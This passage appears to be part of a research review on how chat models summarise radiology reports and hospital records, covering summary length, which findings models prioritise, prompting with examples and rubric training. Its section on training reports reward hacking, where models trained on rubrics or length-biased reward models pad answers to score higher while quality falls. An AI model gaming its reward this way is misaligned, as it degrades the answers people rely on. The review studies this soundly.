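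The rewriting achieved its aim of making the reports easier to understand. Twenty-one laypeople rated the texts for understandability on a scale from 1 to 5, and GPT-4o's versions averaged 4.4, against 1.5 for the original reports. Two radiologists found mistakes that could harm a patient in six of Mixtral's 60 texts, five of Llama's and none of GPT-4o's. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* similarly found that 63 psychiatric notes grew from an average of 87.5 words to 121.8 when a model rewrote them for patients. Both studies tested rewriting, so neither is evidence about summarising.

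There is therefore little support for the claim that chat models' summaries are as long as the source. It holds for one trial note when the prompt simply asked for a summary, for two of 15 short discharge notes, and for a small share of Mixtral's CT reports. The critics' charge would matter most for impressions written by GPT-4 and its successors, but for those the studies here give only compression ratios for two X-rays and an estimate for Moffitt. Any group that has run such a test already has both texts and could easily publish the ratio.

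### When the model writes less than the doctor

In the reader study by Van Veen and colleagues, physicians often preferred summaries by GPT-4, prompted with worked examples, to those by medical experts, partly because GPT-4's were more concise. But *Comparison of the Quality of Discharge Letters Written by Large Language Models* found that GPT-4's discharge letters scored lower than those of junior clinicians on conciseness, though higher on the information provided.

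*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) set a much tighter length limit. Emergency physicians often open a note with a "one-liner", a single sentence on who the patient is, what history matters and why they have come. GPT-4o first selected the types of notes that seemed relevant, then wrote one-liners for 99 visits, with three similar cases as examples. The notes available for each patient averaged 5,598 words, so even a long sentence of 56 words would be a hundredth of that length.

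Emergency physicians preferred GPT-4o's sentence in 50 cases and the original physician's in 38, and rated the two equal in the remaining 11. They also rated GPT-4o higher for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. The comparison somewhat favoured the model because raters checked both sentences against the notes it had received, so anything the original physician had learned at the bedside could look unsupported. Still, a model that could only reword its source would not have managed this task.

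The largest of these studies, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), compared 292 pairs of hospital courses, the accounts of patients' stays, from 16 departments of a Dutch university hospital. The AI versions came from an Epic Systems tool that runs on GPT-4o with a prompt to leave out routine details. GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians gave GPT-4o a median of 5.0 for conciseness and the physicians 4.5. For completeness, they gave GPT-4o 4.5 and the physicians 5.0.

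Twenty of GPT-4o's summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten of these lacked the clinical course and nine lacked the management plan, both important parts of a summary. GPT-4o's summaries ranged from 68 to 176 words, while the physicians' ranged from 40 to 966. A long and complicated stay therefore got at most about 2.6 times as many words as the simplest one.

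## Can general-purpose models tell which findings matter most?

General-purpose models can tell which findings matter most, to some extent. They separate relevant from irrelevant material fairly well, and when researchers ask them to rate importance directly, the better ones come close to physicians' ratings. However, their summaries follow those ratings only loosely. Few tests have used real patient records, and the best result comes from one in which the model was given the reason for the patient's visit.

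A summary's length doesn't show whether it puts the most important finding first. In the chest X-ray report described earlier, that finding was a hazy patch that might be an infection. "Heart looks large, bones intact" would be a very short summary of that report, but useless because it omits the patch. A hundred-word impression that opened with the patch and then covered everything else would be wordy, but a doctor who read only the first line would get what they needed. The printed examples from GPT models differ in what they put first. GPT-4.1's long impression for the cancer patient opened with the answer to the main question, while GPT-4 opened both of its chest X-ray summaries with a tracheostomy tube that the radiologists had left out.

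### Shrinking the summary to see what survives

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) inferred which information models prioritise from what they leave out of shorter summaries. A ten-word summary should keep what the model ranks highest. The researchers had 13 models from 2023 and 2024 summarise the same texts in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The medical texts were 200 abstracts of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. The others were sections of astrophysics and computational linguistics papers, and meeting transcripts.

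To track what each summary kept, they went through these steps:

1. GPT-4o wrote questions that most texts of a given kind would answer, such as what the main outcome of a trial was. After the researchers had merged duplicates, 21 questions remained for the trial abstracts.
2. A small model answered each question from the full text and split the answer into single claims.
3. Another model checked which of those claims each summary supported.

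The answerability of question *t* from summary *s* is the share of claims that survive:

*f*(*t*, *s*) = (1 / |*A*ₜ|) × Σ *e*(*a*, *s*)

Here *A*ₜ is the set of claims in the full answer, and |*A*ₜ| is the number of claims. The sum runs over every claim *a* in the set, and *e*(*a*, *s*) is 1 if the summary *s* supports the claim and 0 if it does not. If the full answer contains five claims, and the 20-word summary supports two of them while the 100-word summary supports four, answerability is 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. Averaging over all the abstracts that answer the question gives one score per question and summary length. The questions that score well even in the shortest summaries are the ones the model treats as important.

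The models prioritised information in a clear order. Even ten-word summaries usually included the trial's topic and the condition being treated, whereas study design and statistical significance appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. How often abstracts mentioned a type of information did not determine its place in this order. For example, only 26% of abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered these effects fairly consistently.

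### Stable priorities, but whose?

Trienes and colleagues then asked 18 people with training in the relevant fields to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. Three physicians rated the questions for the trial abstracts. The models also rated the questions, under nearly the same instructions. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the four kinds of text, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column gives the scores expected from random ratings or randomly chosen sentences.

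| Comparison | Average of models | GPT-4o | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities in summaries, run against run | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Stated ratings, run against run | 0.45 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Stated ratings against summaries | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Stated ratings against people | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Summaries against people | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Summaries made of random sentences score 0.92, which makes the 0.98 less impressive. Averaging over a whole collection of texts removes most of the variation between runs, and random selection presumably tends to pick up answers to the same questions each time, the answers that take up the most text. A stricter check compares the individual claims a model chose each time it summarised the trial abstracts. These choices agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, which is still high, so the models do consistently prioritise some claims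 over others.

Those priorities match people's poorly. The models' summaries correlated with human ratings at 0.24, barely above the random sentences. On the trial abstracts alone, the random sentences had the slightly higher correlation, at 0.31 against 0.25 for the models.

GPT-4o could state sensible priorities when asked, but its summaries did not follow them. On the trial abstracts, its stated ratings correlated with the physicians' ratings at 0.56, while the three physicians' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.46. With so few raters and questions, the difference means little, but GPT-4o evidently agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. Its summaries of the abstracts correlated with the physicians' ratings at only 0.24.

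Some of the questions that Trienes and colleagues print show where the differences lie. All scores here run from 1 to 5.

| Question about the trial | Models' summaries | Models' stated rating | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| What was the main intervention? | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| How did the groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Which results were statistically significant? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
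| How were participants selected and divided? | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| What do the findings imply or recommend? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The summaries kept the trial authors' recommendations and often dropped the numbers. The physicians wanted the reverse, and one commented that readers should work out the implications themselves. In all six rows, the stated rating is closer than the summaries to the physicians' view.

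This is weak evidence about hospital reports, though. The texts were trial abstracts, which are already summaries written to a standard pattern, and none were patient reports. The abstracts averaged only 290 words, and the main comparison with human ratings used 200-word summaries, which leave little out, although the other lengths gave similar correlations on these texts. The physicians also rated how important each kind of information is in general, but in a radiology report that depends on the specific finding. Heart size is worth mentioning if the heart is enlarged and usually not if it is normal, and ratings of this type can't show whether a model would separate the two cases.

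### Do newer models do better?

General-purpose models seem able to tell which sentences matter most on ordinary web pages. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 120 pages on which at least twelve people had highlighted passages for their own use. They asked models to rank each page's sentences by importance and took the top fifth of each ranking. Since readers tend to highlight long sentences near the start, they compared each frequently highlighted sentence with others of similar length and position on the same page. GPT-5.4's top fifth included 38.4% of the frequently highlighted sentences and 19.9% of the comparison sentences. A single human reader, scored the same way, did about as well as GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 5 did slightly better than both.

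Nakayashiki and Watanabe both work for Glasp, the company that runs the highlighting service. Highlights record what people wanted to keep, which may differ from what matters. A word-counting method from 1958 also achieved nearly half of GPT-5.4's advantage. Nakayashiki and Watanabe discuss the apparent conflict with Trienes and colleagues but don't resolve it. One difference they mention is that they asked for a ranking, whereas Trienes and colleagues derived one from summaries. That would fit the GPT-4o results above, where the stated ratings were much better than the summaries.

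Asking a model directly which points matter most doesn't always work well. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 to list the most important clauses in documents ranging from news stories to courtroom transcripts. They counted a clause as important if at least one of five human summaries covered it. The two models' lists overlapped with an F1 of only 0.46. GPT-5.6-terra found only 16% of the important clauses, but 74% of the clauses it listed were important by this standard, so it mostly listed too few. When it was given one worked example, it found 45% of the important clauses, but the proportion of its listed clauses that were important fell to 55%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how important a clause had to be to make the list. The researchers had also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save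 money, which may have worsened the results.

The gap in content remains when finished summaries are compared. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models judged their own and one another's summaries against human ones. The human summaries still won 70% to 95% of the comparisons, and human raters also favoured them. Their lead was much larger on informativeness and faithfulness to the source than on coherence and conciseness. These texts were not clinical either.

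### Sentences from patient records

*MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) came closer to clinical work. In it, 36 physician trainees marked each sentence of 1,300 exam-style patient cases as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant to a question about the case. Given the same instructions, GPT-4o agreed with the trainees' labels 47.7% of the time. For three open models, the researchers estimated relevance from how much each sentence influenced the answer, and agreement ranged from 45% to 66%. A common error was to treat an extreme laboratory value as relevant when it had no bearing on the question. Most of the models answered more accurately after the researchers removed the sentences that trainees considered unimportant.

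Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) ran the best test on real records in *OmitEHR*. They took notes from 5,000 hospital stays, each with the hospital course a clinician had written at the time, and trained a small model, OmitEHR, to predict which sentences in the notes a clinician's summary would cover. For comparison, they asked GPT-5-mini, a small general-purpose model without this training, to estimate the same thing.

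On the 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini ranked a sentence related to the summary above an unrelated one about 86% of the time, against 82% for OmitEHR. A difference that small could easily be chance. The test was also lenient, because it counted even indirectly related sentences, which make up more than a third of all the sentences in the notes. A stricter version counted only facts the summary states outright, roughly one sentence in 18. GPT-5-mini then fell to 69%, while a version of OmitEHR trained for this target reached 85%. This gap could still be chance on that measure (p = 0.095), but it was significant on another that puts more weight on the top of the ranking.

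GPT-5-mini thus seems able to find the relevant part of a record but much less able to pick out the few facts in it that a clinician would write down. This would lead to the over-inclusion described in the previous section.

A second experiment gave a similar result. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote hospital courses for 25 stays, and OmitEHR and GPT-5-mini each listed the ten most important facts that seemed to be missing from each summary. Two clinicians judged whether each fact was a real omission, without knowing which method had listed it. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 facts per summary from OmitEHR and 3.32 from GPT-5-mini. Both clinicians confirmed an average of 2.84 from OmitEHR and 0.68 from GPT-5-mini. The two methods did about equally well on the top fact in each list.

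Lin and colleagues used data from only one hospital, and OmitEHR was trained on summaries written there, so part of its advantage may come from training on that hospital's conventions. GPT-5-mini is also far from the strongest general-purpose model available, and a larger one might match OmitEHR.

### The usefulness quotient

Doctors at University Hospital Basel tried GPT-4o in a clinic for diseases of the brain's blood vessels, mostly aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Indrakanti, Heierle and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction and Summarization for Neurovascular Consultations with GPT-4o*, describe how it prepared a structured summary for each of 70 patients before their appointments. One section covered earlier scans of the head. A clinician marked everything in that section as relevant or irrelevant to the coming consultation, and the researchers calculated:

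usefulness quotient = useful words / all words in the section

For example, a 300-word section with 90 useful words scores 0.3. The median score was 1.0, so the clinician found every word useful in at least half of the summaries. The mean was 0.77, so the remaining summaries averaged at most about 0.54.

The quotient fell as the section grew longer. Patients with long sections had many scans, and the clinicians usually cared about only the latest one or two. GPT-4o described every scan with almost no factual errors, but much of what it wrote about the older ones no longer mattered.

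This result was only partly due to GPT-4o, because the clinicians' template called for a summary of every earlier scan. A fairer test of its judgement would have let it choose which scans to include. The quotient also counts only wasted words. It doesn't penalise omissions, and a section scores the same whether the latest scan comes first or last.

### One sentence per patient

The emergency department study by Golchini and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, did let GPT-4o choose which findings to include. Its one-sentence limit is also a much stricter test of selection than a 200-word summary. Twenty-one emergency physicians rated the sentences on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them.

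| Measure | GPT-4o | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Clinical utility | 3.88 | 3.21 |
| Preferred, out of 99 visits (11 ties) | 50 | 38 |

The differences in the ratings are too large to put down to chance, but the difference in preference could be due to chance. Leaving out ties, reviewers chose GPT-4o's sentence 57% of the time (95% confidence interval 46% to 67%). Their comments suggest why they rated its sentences so much higher but preferred them only slightly more often: a single important detail may outweigh better ratings elsewhere. Several reviewers chose the physician's sentence for a detail that changed what they would do, such as unstable vital signs, or an earlier infection with resistant bacteria in a patient with abdominal pain.

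GPT-4o sometimes included a key detail that the physician had left out. One reviewer preferred its sentence because it mentioned a history of irregular heartbeat, which might have explained the patient's fall. GPT-4o also chose notes sensibly, selecting ECG reports for all eight patients who were short of breath and no scan reports for the four psychiatric cases.

Each visit had only one reviewer, so nobody knows how far a second would have agreed. Because the physicians got no credit for what they had learned at the bedside, Golchini and colleagues regard GPT-4o's measured advantage as an upper limit. GPT-4o was also given the patient's main complaint and three example cases. In early trials without the examples, it often presented events from earlier visits as part of the current one. Even so, this is good evidence that a general-purpose model can pick out what matters when it has a narrow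 question and a few examples.

### Important to whom?

Defenders of general-purpose models can reply that no single ranking of findings is correct, because importance depends on who is reading and what they want to know. There is decent evidence for this in *What constitutes a high quality discharge summary?*, for which Yemm, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2014) surveyed 36 junior doctors at a British hospital, who write the summaries, and 42 local general practitioners, who receive them. Both groups ranked four kinds of information about medicines. Changes to the patient's medication came first for 39% of the general practitioners but only 12% of the junior doctors. The survey was small and only a minority of the general practitioners replied, but the difference is large, so a model trained or scored on hospital doctors' summaries could learn the wrong priorities for general practitioners.

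Which findings matter depends on the reader's question as much as on their job. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), one specialist complained about a summary of research, "I was looking for an APPROACH and not therapy". The oncologists at Moffitt, who showed no clear preference between GPT-4.1's long impressions and the radiologists' short ones, may also have wanted different things from the same scan. To allow for such differences, a rubric in *Information Satisfaction* (2026) gives a summary separate scores for capturing the key information and for being useful to a particular person.

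Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, went further and fitted models to individual readers. They trained 29 versions of a small model to write radiology impressions, each to do well on a different measure of quality, then blended them for each reader based on that reader's choices between pairs of impressions. After 100 choices, readers preferred their own blend to an equal mixture in about 92% of comparisons, excluding ties. The readers were simulated by a language model playing different roles, so the result shows that the method can follow differing preferences, but it is weak evidence of what real doctors prefer.

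The reply does weaken some of the evidence against the models, because a low correlation with one clinician's summary, or with three physicians' ratings, partly reflects how much clinicians differ. In the study by Lin and colleagues, the two clinicians who labelled sentences disagreed on 57 of the 300. The reply also explains the Basel result, since a scan that was urgent three years ago may have no bearing on today's appointment.

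Disagreement among doctors doesn't excuse all of the models' omissions, because doctors agree on a good deal. Of those 57 disagreements, 33 were about whether a sentence was unrelated to the summary or only indirectly related, which is the least important distinction on the scale. Readers differ mostly about the middle of the ranking. All three physicians in the study by Trienes and colleagues gave the top rating to the comparison between treatment groups and to the statistical results, but the models' summaries still tended to drop both.

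GPT-4 was right to mention the tracheostomy tube first if the doctor ordered the chest X-ray to check the tube's position, but wrong if the doctor suspected pneumonia. The findings alone don't show why the doctor ordered the X-ray, so a prompt that states the reader's priorities could help. But at Moffitt, GPT-4.1 received the reason for each scan, and its summary for an oncologist still mentioned the pouches in a cancer patient's bowel.

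## Why do chat models write long summaries, and can better instructions fix it?

Chat models probably write long summaries because their training often rewards fuller answers and because prompts rarely specify the reader, length and local style. Researchers have tested the effect of prompts on clinical reports, but the evidence about training comes from other kinds of text, so applying it to summaries is an inference. Better instructions shorten summaries and improve their format, but they are less effective at teaching a model what a particular department considers important.

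### What training rewards

Developers usually turn a language model into a chat model by training it on people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If the scores of answers A and B are *r*(A) and *r*(B), the estimated chance that a person would choose A is:

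P(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, mean a 73% chance that the person chooses A. The developers then adjust the chat model so that its answers get higher scores.

The reward model is trained only on which answer people chose, not why, so it can learn to reward anything the chosen answers have in common. Length is one such feature, since people may unconsciously assume a longer answer is more thorough, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests.

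In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by training small Llama models on three preference datasets and comparing their answers before and after. To separate the effect of length, they also compared the rewards of answers of similar length.

| Type of text | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (WebGPT) | 100 | 230 | 2% |
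| Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| Conversations (RLCD) | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On the general questions, nearly all the improvement in reward came from longer answers. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. A model trained this way beat the original model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained with the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may favour long answers themselves. But picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, so the judges were not choosing on length alone.

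The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little from those data besides a preference for length.

Not all newer reward models have this bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be padded without becoming wrong. Each wrong answer was paired with a correct one of about 171 words and with a wordier correct one of about 477. An older reward model favoured the wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer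 above a long correct one.

Length bias is therefore a plausible explanation for GPT-4's long summaries, but a less certain one for those of late-2026 models. Neither group examined the reward models behind commercial chat models or used clinical text.

### When leaving something out costs more

Training with rubrics could also encourage models to include too much, even if nobody rewards length itself. A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, and developers can have a language model grade each answer against it. Suppose a rubric gives nine points for mentioning various facts and one for avoiding irrelevant material. A model may lose several points by leaving out a fact of doubtful relevance, but at most one by including it.

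Real rubrics look much like this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) classified the criteria for 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, while only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. In HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

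They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions using such rubrics. Three leading models then used scales from 1 to 7 to compare its answers from before and after the training, without seeing the rubrics.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

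The same judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not.

The pattern resembles the radiologists' ratings of GPT-4.1 at Moffitt. However, Mahmoud and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. They changed the grader's strictness but never the rubric's balance, so they can't show that the balance caused the extra length. In addition, their model answered questions rather than summarising records.

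Rubric scores can also make long answers look better than they are. In *MeditronFO* (2026), further training on medical data raised one base model's HealthBench score from 39.4 to 49.3 but also lengthened its answers from 3,250 to 5,061 characters, so medical training by itself evidently doesn't make a model brief. Deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 cut the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6.

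Developers who use the adjusted score have a reason to shorten answers, and some current models are fairly terse. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) implies that GPT-5.6-sol's HealthBench answers average 1,700 characters on one set of questions and 3,100 on another, compared with about 4,100 and 4,400 for the medical model KMed-31B. These were answers to medical queries, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6-sol would also write shorter impressions than GPT-4.1.

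### What the prompt leaves out

Some of the excess length may come from the request. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 46,485 different prompts over 11 months in Scout, a tool that lets staff at Duke University's hospitals ask questions about a patient's record. The paper gives "summarize this admission" as an example of what a user might enter. That prompt doesn't specify whether the summary is for a surgeon or a family doctor, or whether it should be three lines or a page long.

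General requests for brevity help only a little. GPT-4.1 wrote long impressions at Moffitt despite repeated requests to be concise. The word "concise" is imprecise and could mean 40 words or 75.

Chat models may also write long summaries because they lack examples of what a department's radiologists leave out. Hospitals keep most of their reports private, so a general-purpose model was probably trained on few from any given department. Radiologists there might, for instance, omit normal bones once they have written that the cancer is stable. A sample impression in the prompt would show this habit as well as the expected length. This explanation is easier to test than the ones about training, because researchers can add a local report to the prompt and see what changes.

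### Showing the model an example

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer*, ran this test on Chinese reports from a cancer hospital in Beijing. They used 100 reports each from CT, ultrasound and PET-CT, which combines CT with a scan of the body's metabolism. All the patients had known or suspected lung cancer. Each prompt asked for a concise and clear impression and included zero, one or three example reports, chosen at random from the same hospital.

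Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist rated the impressions from five commercial chat models, including ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on scales from 1 to 5. They did not know which model or prompt had produced each impression. The table shows their scores averaged over the models, excluding ERNIE Bot for PET-CT because the prompts with examples were too long for it.

| Scan and quality | No example | One example | Three examples |
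|---|---|---|---|
| CT: completeness | 4.70 | 4.65 | 4.67 |
| CT: correctness | 3.96 | 4.13 | 4.15 |
| CT: conciseness | 2.15 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| CT: likeness to the radiologist's writing | 2.63 | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| Ultrasound: completeness | 4.38 | 4.25 | 4.39 |
| Ultrasound: correctness | 3.71 | 3.84 | 4.03 |
| Ultrasound: conciseness | 2.10 | 3.63 | 3.75 |
| Ultrasound: likeness to the radiologist's writing | 2.58 | 3.46 | 3.71 |
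| PET-CT: completeness | 3.95 | 3.90 | 3.87 |
| PET-CT: correctness | 3.48 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| PET-CT: conciseness | 2.85 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| PET-CT: likeness to the radiologist's writing | 2.66 | 2.76 | 2.90 |

For CT and ultrasound, a single random example produced most of the improvement. Conciseness rose by about one and a half points and likeness to the radiologist's wording and style by nearly one, while completeness hardly changed. Since the raters judged completeness against the radiologist's impression, the models must have cut mainly things the radiologist had left out. This suggests that examples somewhat improve the choice of content as well as the length.

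Examples did little to make summaries more concise for PET-CT, which has the longest findings. Claude's conciseness score fell from 2.68 with no example to 2.10 with three. The radiologists' PET-CT impressions were much longer than their ultrasound ones, so the examples may have led the models to write long ones too.

The impressions were still not good enough to use unchanged. When raters scored whether an impression could replace the radiologist's, the highest average for any combination of model and prompt was 3.54 for CT, 3.71 for ultrasound and 2.99 for PET-CT. The raters differed a lot on this question, with one giving the best ultrasound impressions an average of 2.97 and another 4.56.

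The scores are also somewhat inflated, because Hu and colleagues first removed explanations, disclaimers and other material that did not belong in an impression. Most of the models date from around the start of 2024, and all the reports came from one hospital. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that much of the wordiness comes from not giving the models a local example, at least for shorter reports.

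### Setting a limit and dividing the work

Instructions can also state a target length. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a multi-step system for answering medical questions, reports that average answer length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789 after a target of 2,000 to 3,000 was added to the prompt. The prompt also listed what to cut, such as introductory sentences, and what to keep, such as doses and warning signs.

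However, a limit can be too tight. In the same data, answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average rubric score, 0.47, because they dropped key facts. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The right limit for an impression would be much lower, and a hospital would have to find it by testing.

The order of instructions matters too. Hartsock and colleagues compared five ways of prompting Mixtral to shorten CT reports and organise them by organ. The table shows the number of failures among the 814 reports. A Conciseness Percentage above 100% means that Mixtral lengthened the report.

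| Instructions | Wrong format | Above 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Organise only | 58 | 16 |
| Organise, then shorten | 181 | 2 |
| Shorten, then organise | 88 | 0 |
| Organise and shorten in one prompt | 75 | 7 |
| The same, with separate prompts for findings and impression | 23 | 36 |

Shortening a report before organising it was the only approach that never made the report longer. Mixtral also replaced findings with "None" least often with this approach. Hartsock and colleagues think it works best because a shorter report is easier to organise without losing anything.

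The reports already contained the radiologists' impressions, and with the best approach Mixtral condensed those instead of writing new ones from the findings. The study is therefore good evidence about length and format, but it provides little evidence about whether prompting can teach a model to choose the important findings.

### Deciding the contents in advance

Doctors can make part of that choice themselves. In *extract-then-write* summarising, a model first looks for answers to a fixed list of questions, then writes the summary from those answers, leaving out all other facts.

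Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, built such a system for patients entering hospital with heart failure. It works as follows:

1. Doctors draw up a list of what a colleague needs to know, such as how well the heart pumps, which heart procedures the patient has had and which drugs they take.
2. The system picks a few recent notes, including the last discharge summary and the last heart ultrasound report.
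3. GPT-4o searches each note for every item on the list.
4. The system groups the answers by item and keeps the type and date of the note each came from.
5. GPT-4o turns the answers into a summary, points out contradictions between notes and adds references so that a doctor can check them.

In a pilot, eight physicians used it to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients' heart failure, working either from the record alone or from the record and the summary. They took an average of 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.46). Accuracy was about the same, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without.

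Physicians who relied more on the summary finished faster, but they chose how much to use it. They may have used it more when the case was easy or the summary was good, so this correlation doesn't show that the summary saved time. Even so, seven of the eight physicians believed it would save them time in practice.

Judging by their ratings, a list may not completely stop the model from including too much. They rated 89.7% of the summaries very or somewhat comprehensive, but only 65.5% very or somewhat relevant. They also trusted the summaries less for things that might be absent. They answered 82.7% of questions about heart procedures from the summary alone, but only 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. If a summary mentions no such reason, there may be none, or GPT-4o may have missed it.

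Verma and colleagues did not compare their summaries with GPT-4o summaries written from a simple prompt, so the pilot can't show how much the list helped. The questions were also about heart failure, which the list was designed for. A doctor might equally need to know about a recent cancer diagnosis, which a list limited to heart failure could leave out. *RadTimeline* (2026) uses a related approach for chest scans, arranging the findings from a patient's successive reports in a table by date.

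### A small model with a lot of help

LiteMedDoc combines several of these remedies. It writes hospital courses for patients who have had coronary bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*. They built it around the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own computer, and did not fine-tune the model.

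The system first uses fixed rules to separate lasting facts, such as the patient's age and diagnoses, from events, and to divide the events into before, during and after surgery. For drugs and test results, it keeps only the changes, such as the day a drug was started or a result became abnormal. This roughly halves the input, which averages 3,937 words. The system then finds summaries of similar past patients and adds them to the prompt as examples. The researchers had already improved the prompt in rounds, using feedback on its output for past cases and keeping revisions that raised the automatic scores.

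They tested each part on 403 cases from MIMIC. In the table, AlignScore measures factual consistency with the record, and both scores run from 0 to 1.

| System | ROUGE-L | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| With the sorted record | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| With similar summaries | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| With both | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| With both and the improved prompt (LiteMedDoc) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
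| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Adding similar summaries to an unsorted record made almost no difference, presumably because the prompt was already too long and cluttered. The improved prompt raised ROUGE-L the most, but AlignScore barely rose, and a score for shared medical concepts stayed at 0.30. The improved prompt therefore seems to have brought the wording and layout closer to the surgeons' summaries without much changing which medical facts the model included. The fine-tuned version of the same model matched LiteMedDoc on ROUGE-L and did better on both other scores.

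Fifteen heart surgeons then rated LiteMedDoc's summaries of ten cases on scales from 1 to 5, with the original physician's summary alongside.

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | 3.93 |
| Completeness | 3.79 |
| Readability | 3.75 |
| Correctness | 3.56 |
| Overall | 3.13 |

The surgeons liked the orderly structure and the lack of padding. The overall rating was just above 3, the researchers' threshold for a usable draft. Of the 150 ratings for correctness, 35 were 1 or 2, and 26 of those were given because the surgeons thought the days since surgery had been miscounted. Gao and colleagues checked the dates and found no such errors in LiteMedDoc's ten summaries, but found them in four of the ten physicians' notes. The surgeons had apparently marked the model down because its count differed from a colleague's mistaken one, so the correctness rating is probably too low.

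These ratings are preliminary because the surgeons knew that a model had written the summaries and did not rate the physicians' versions for comparison. The researchers had also excluded physicians' summaries of fewer than 150 words, so LiteMedDoc's summaries were never compared with very brief ones. LiteMedDoc's automatic scores fell sharply on records over 5,000 words, which often describe the complicated stays where a good summary matters most.

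### Where instructions stop helping

Length and format are relatively easy to fix, because a hospital can write one reusable prompt that includes a word limit, the intended reader and a few of its own reports. Scout users at Duke have already saved 752 prompts for reuse.

Choosing what to include is harder than keeping to a requested length. Given the same request for about 100 words, GPT-4 included more superfluous information than English general practitioners did. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which also trained models on medical rubrics, one version's answers were 42% shorter but no more appropriate.

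Examples can convey some of a department's judgement, as the CT and ultrasound results from Beijing show, but three random reports can't cover every situation. A radiologist who includes an incidental thyroid nodule in one impression and omits it from the next may have good reasons that appear in neither report. A written list makes those reasons explicit, but someone has to write one for each disease and decide what to do about findings that aren't on it.

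## How does fine-tuning teach a model to condense, and what can go wrong?

Fine-tuning teaches a model to condense by training it to predict, token by token, the summaries that clinicians wrote for thousands of reports. The model can learn from these examples how long a summary should be, which findings to include and how the department words them, without explicit rules. It also learns other patterns the summaries share, such as stock phrases for normal reports and comparisons with earlier scans that aren't in its input.

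### Learning from the next token

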